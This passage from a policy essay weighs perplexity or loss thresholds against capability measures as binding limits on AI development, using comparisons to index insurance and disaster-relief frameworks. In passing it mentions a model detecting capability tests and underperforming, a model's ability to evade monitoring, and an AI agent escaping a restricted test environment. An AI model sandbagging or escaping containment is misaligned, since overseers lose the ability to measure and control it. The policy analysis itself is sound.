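| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
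| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher, and OpenAI's own results show the same pattern. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores though they are almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss would have missed most of the change between them. This is basis risk, since the index can barely move while the capability it stands for keeps growing.

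Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity score worse without making the model weaker. This is a good reason to doubt perplexity as a limit. An AI developer trains the model and usually runs the test, so it can tamper with the result more easily than Colorado's farmers, who had to drive to the rain gauges.

Perplexity scores can be hard to compare even if every developer reports them honestly. Models read text in fragments, and each developer decides how to split it. Suppose a model gives each word a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16 per word. If each word were split into two fragments, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity per fragment would be 4, although the model predicts the text equally well. Scoring every model per character would fix that, but developers would still need to use the same test passages and keep them out of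 the training data.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Complying with the limit might therefore make a company's models more dangerous.

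Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. This is a better index, provided a limit applies when any one of the measures crosses its threshold. Suppose the loss limit is set at GPT-4.5's level and the capability limit at 140. The loss limit would stop only GPT-4.5, and the capability limit would stop only o1 and o3. A rule that applies when a model crosses either limit would therefore stop three of the four models, while a rule that requires crossing both would stop none.

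But the additional measures also have problems. A model can detect a capability test and underperform, and Anthropic's measurement of research speed led to a dispute over the difference between 1.97 and 2. Perplexity is probably most useful as one warning sign among several, especially for noticing a sudden improvement in pretraining.

### Is it too early for binding thresholds?

There is a good case for waiting before setting limits on AI models. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in response to OpenAI's figures, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit chosen now could therefore stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. The World Bank's pandemic insurance showed how hard it can be to change a bad condition once people have signed a contract. A company that commits to a limit alone may also fall behind less cautious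 rivals and lose influence over how the technology develops.

The case against waiting is that a company with discretion can always find a reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. If every developer reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a slower pace. Donors to a relief appeal face a similar problem when each waits for another to pay first.

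Discretion can sometimes work. Constantin reports OpenAI's account of a pause in September, when the company stopped both training and testing its strongest models following an AI agent's escape from a restricted test environment. OpenAI did this even though it meant losing ground to competitors. But the pause came only after the escape, which is a bit like sending food only after a famine has been declared.

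Uncertainty about the right threshold is a better argument for temporary limits than for having none. CERF typically approves a framework for two years, then reviews it. Because AI is changing faster than the climates these frameworks cover, developers could agree to review their limits every six months, with outside evaluators measuring the indices and the safeguards specified beforehand. If the developers couldn't agree on a replacement, the old limit should stay in force. Otherwise, a company could escape the limit by arguing until it expired.
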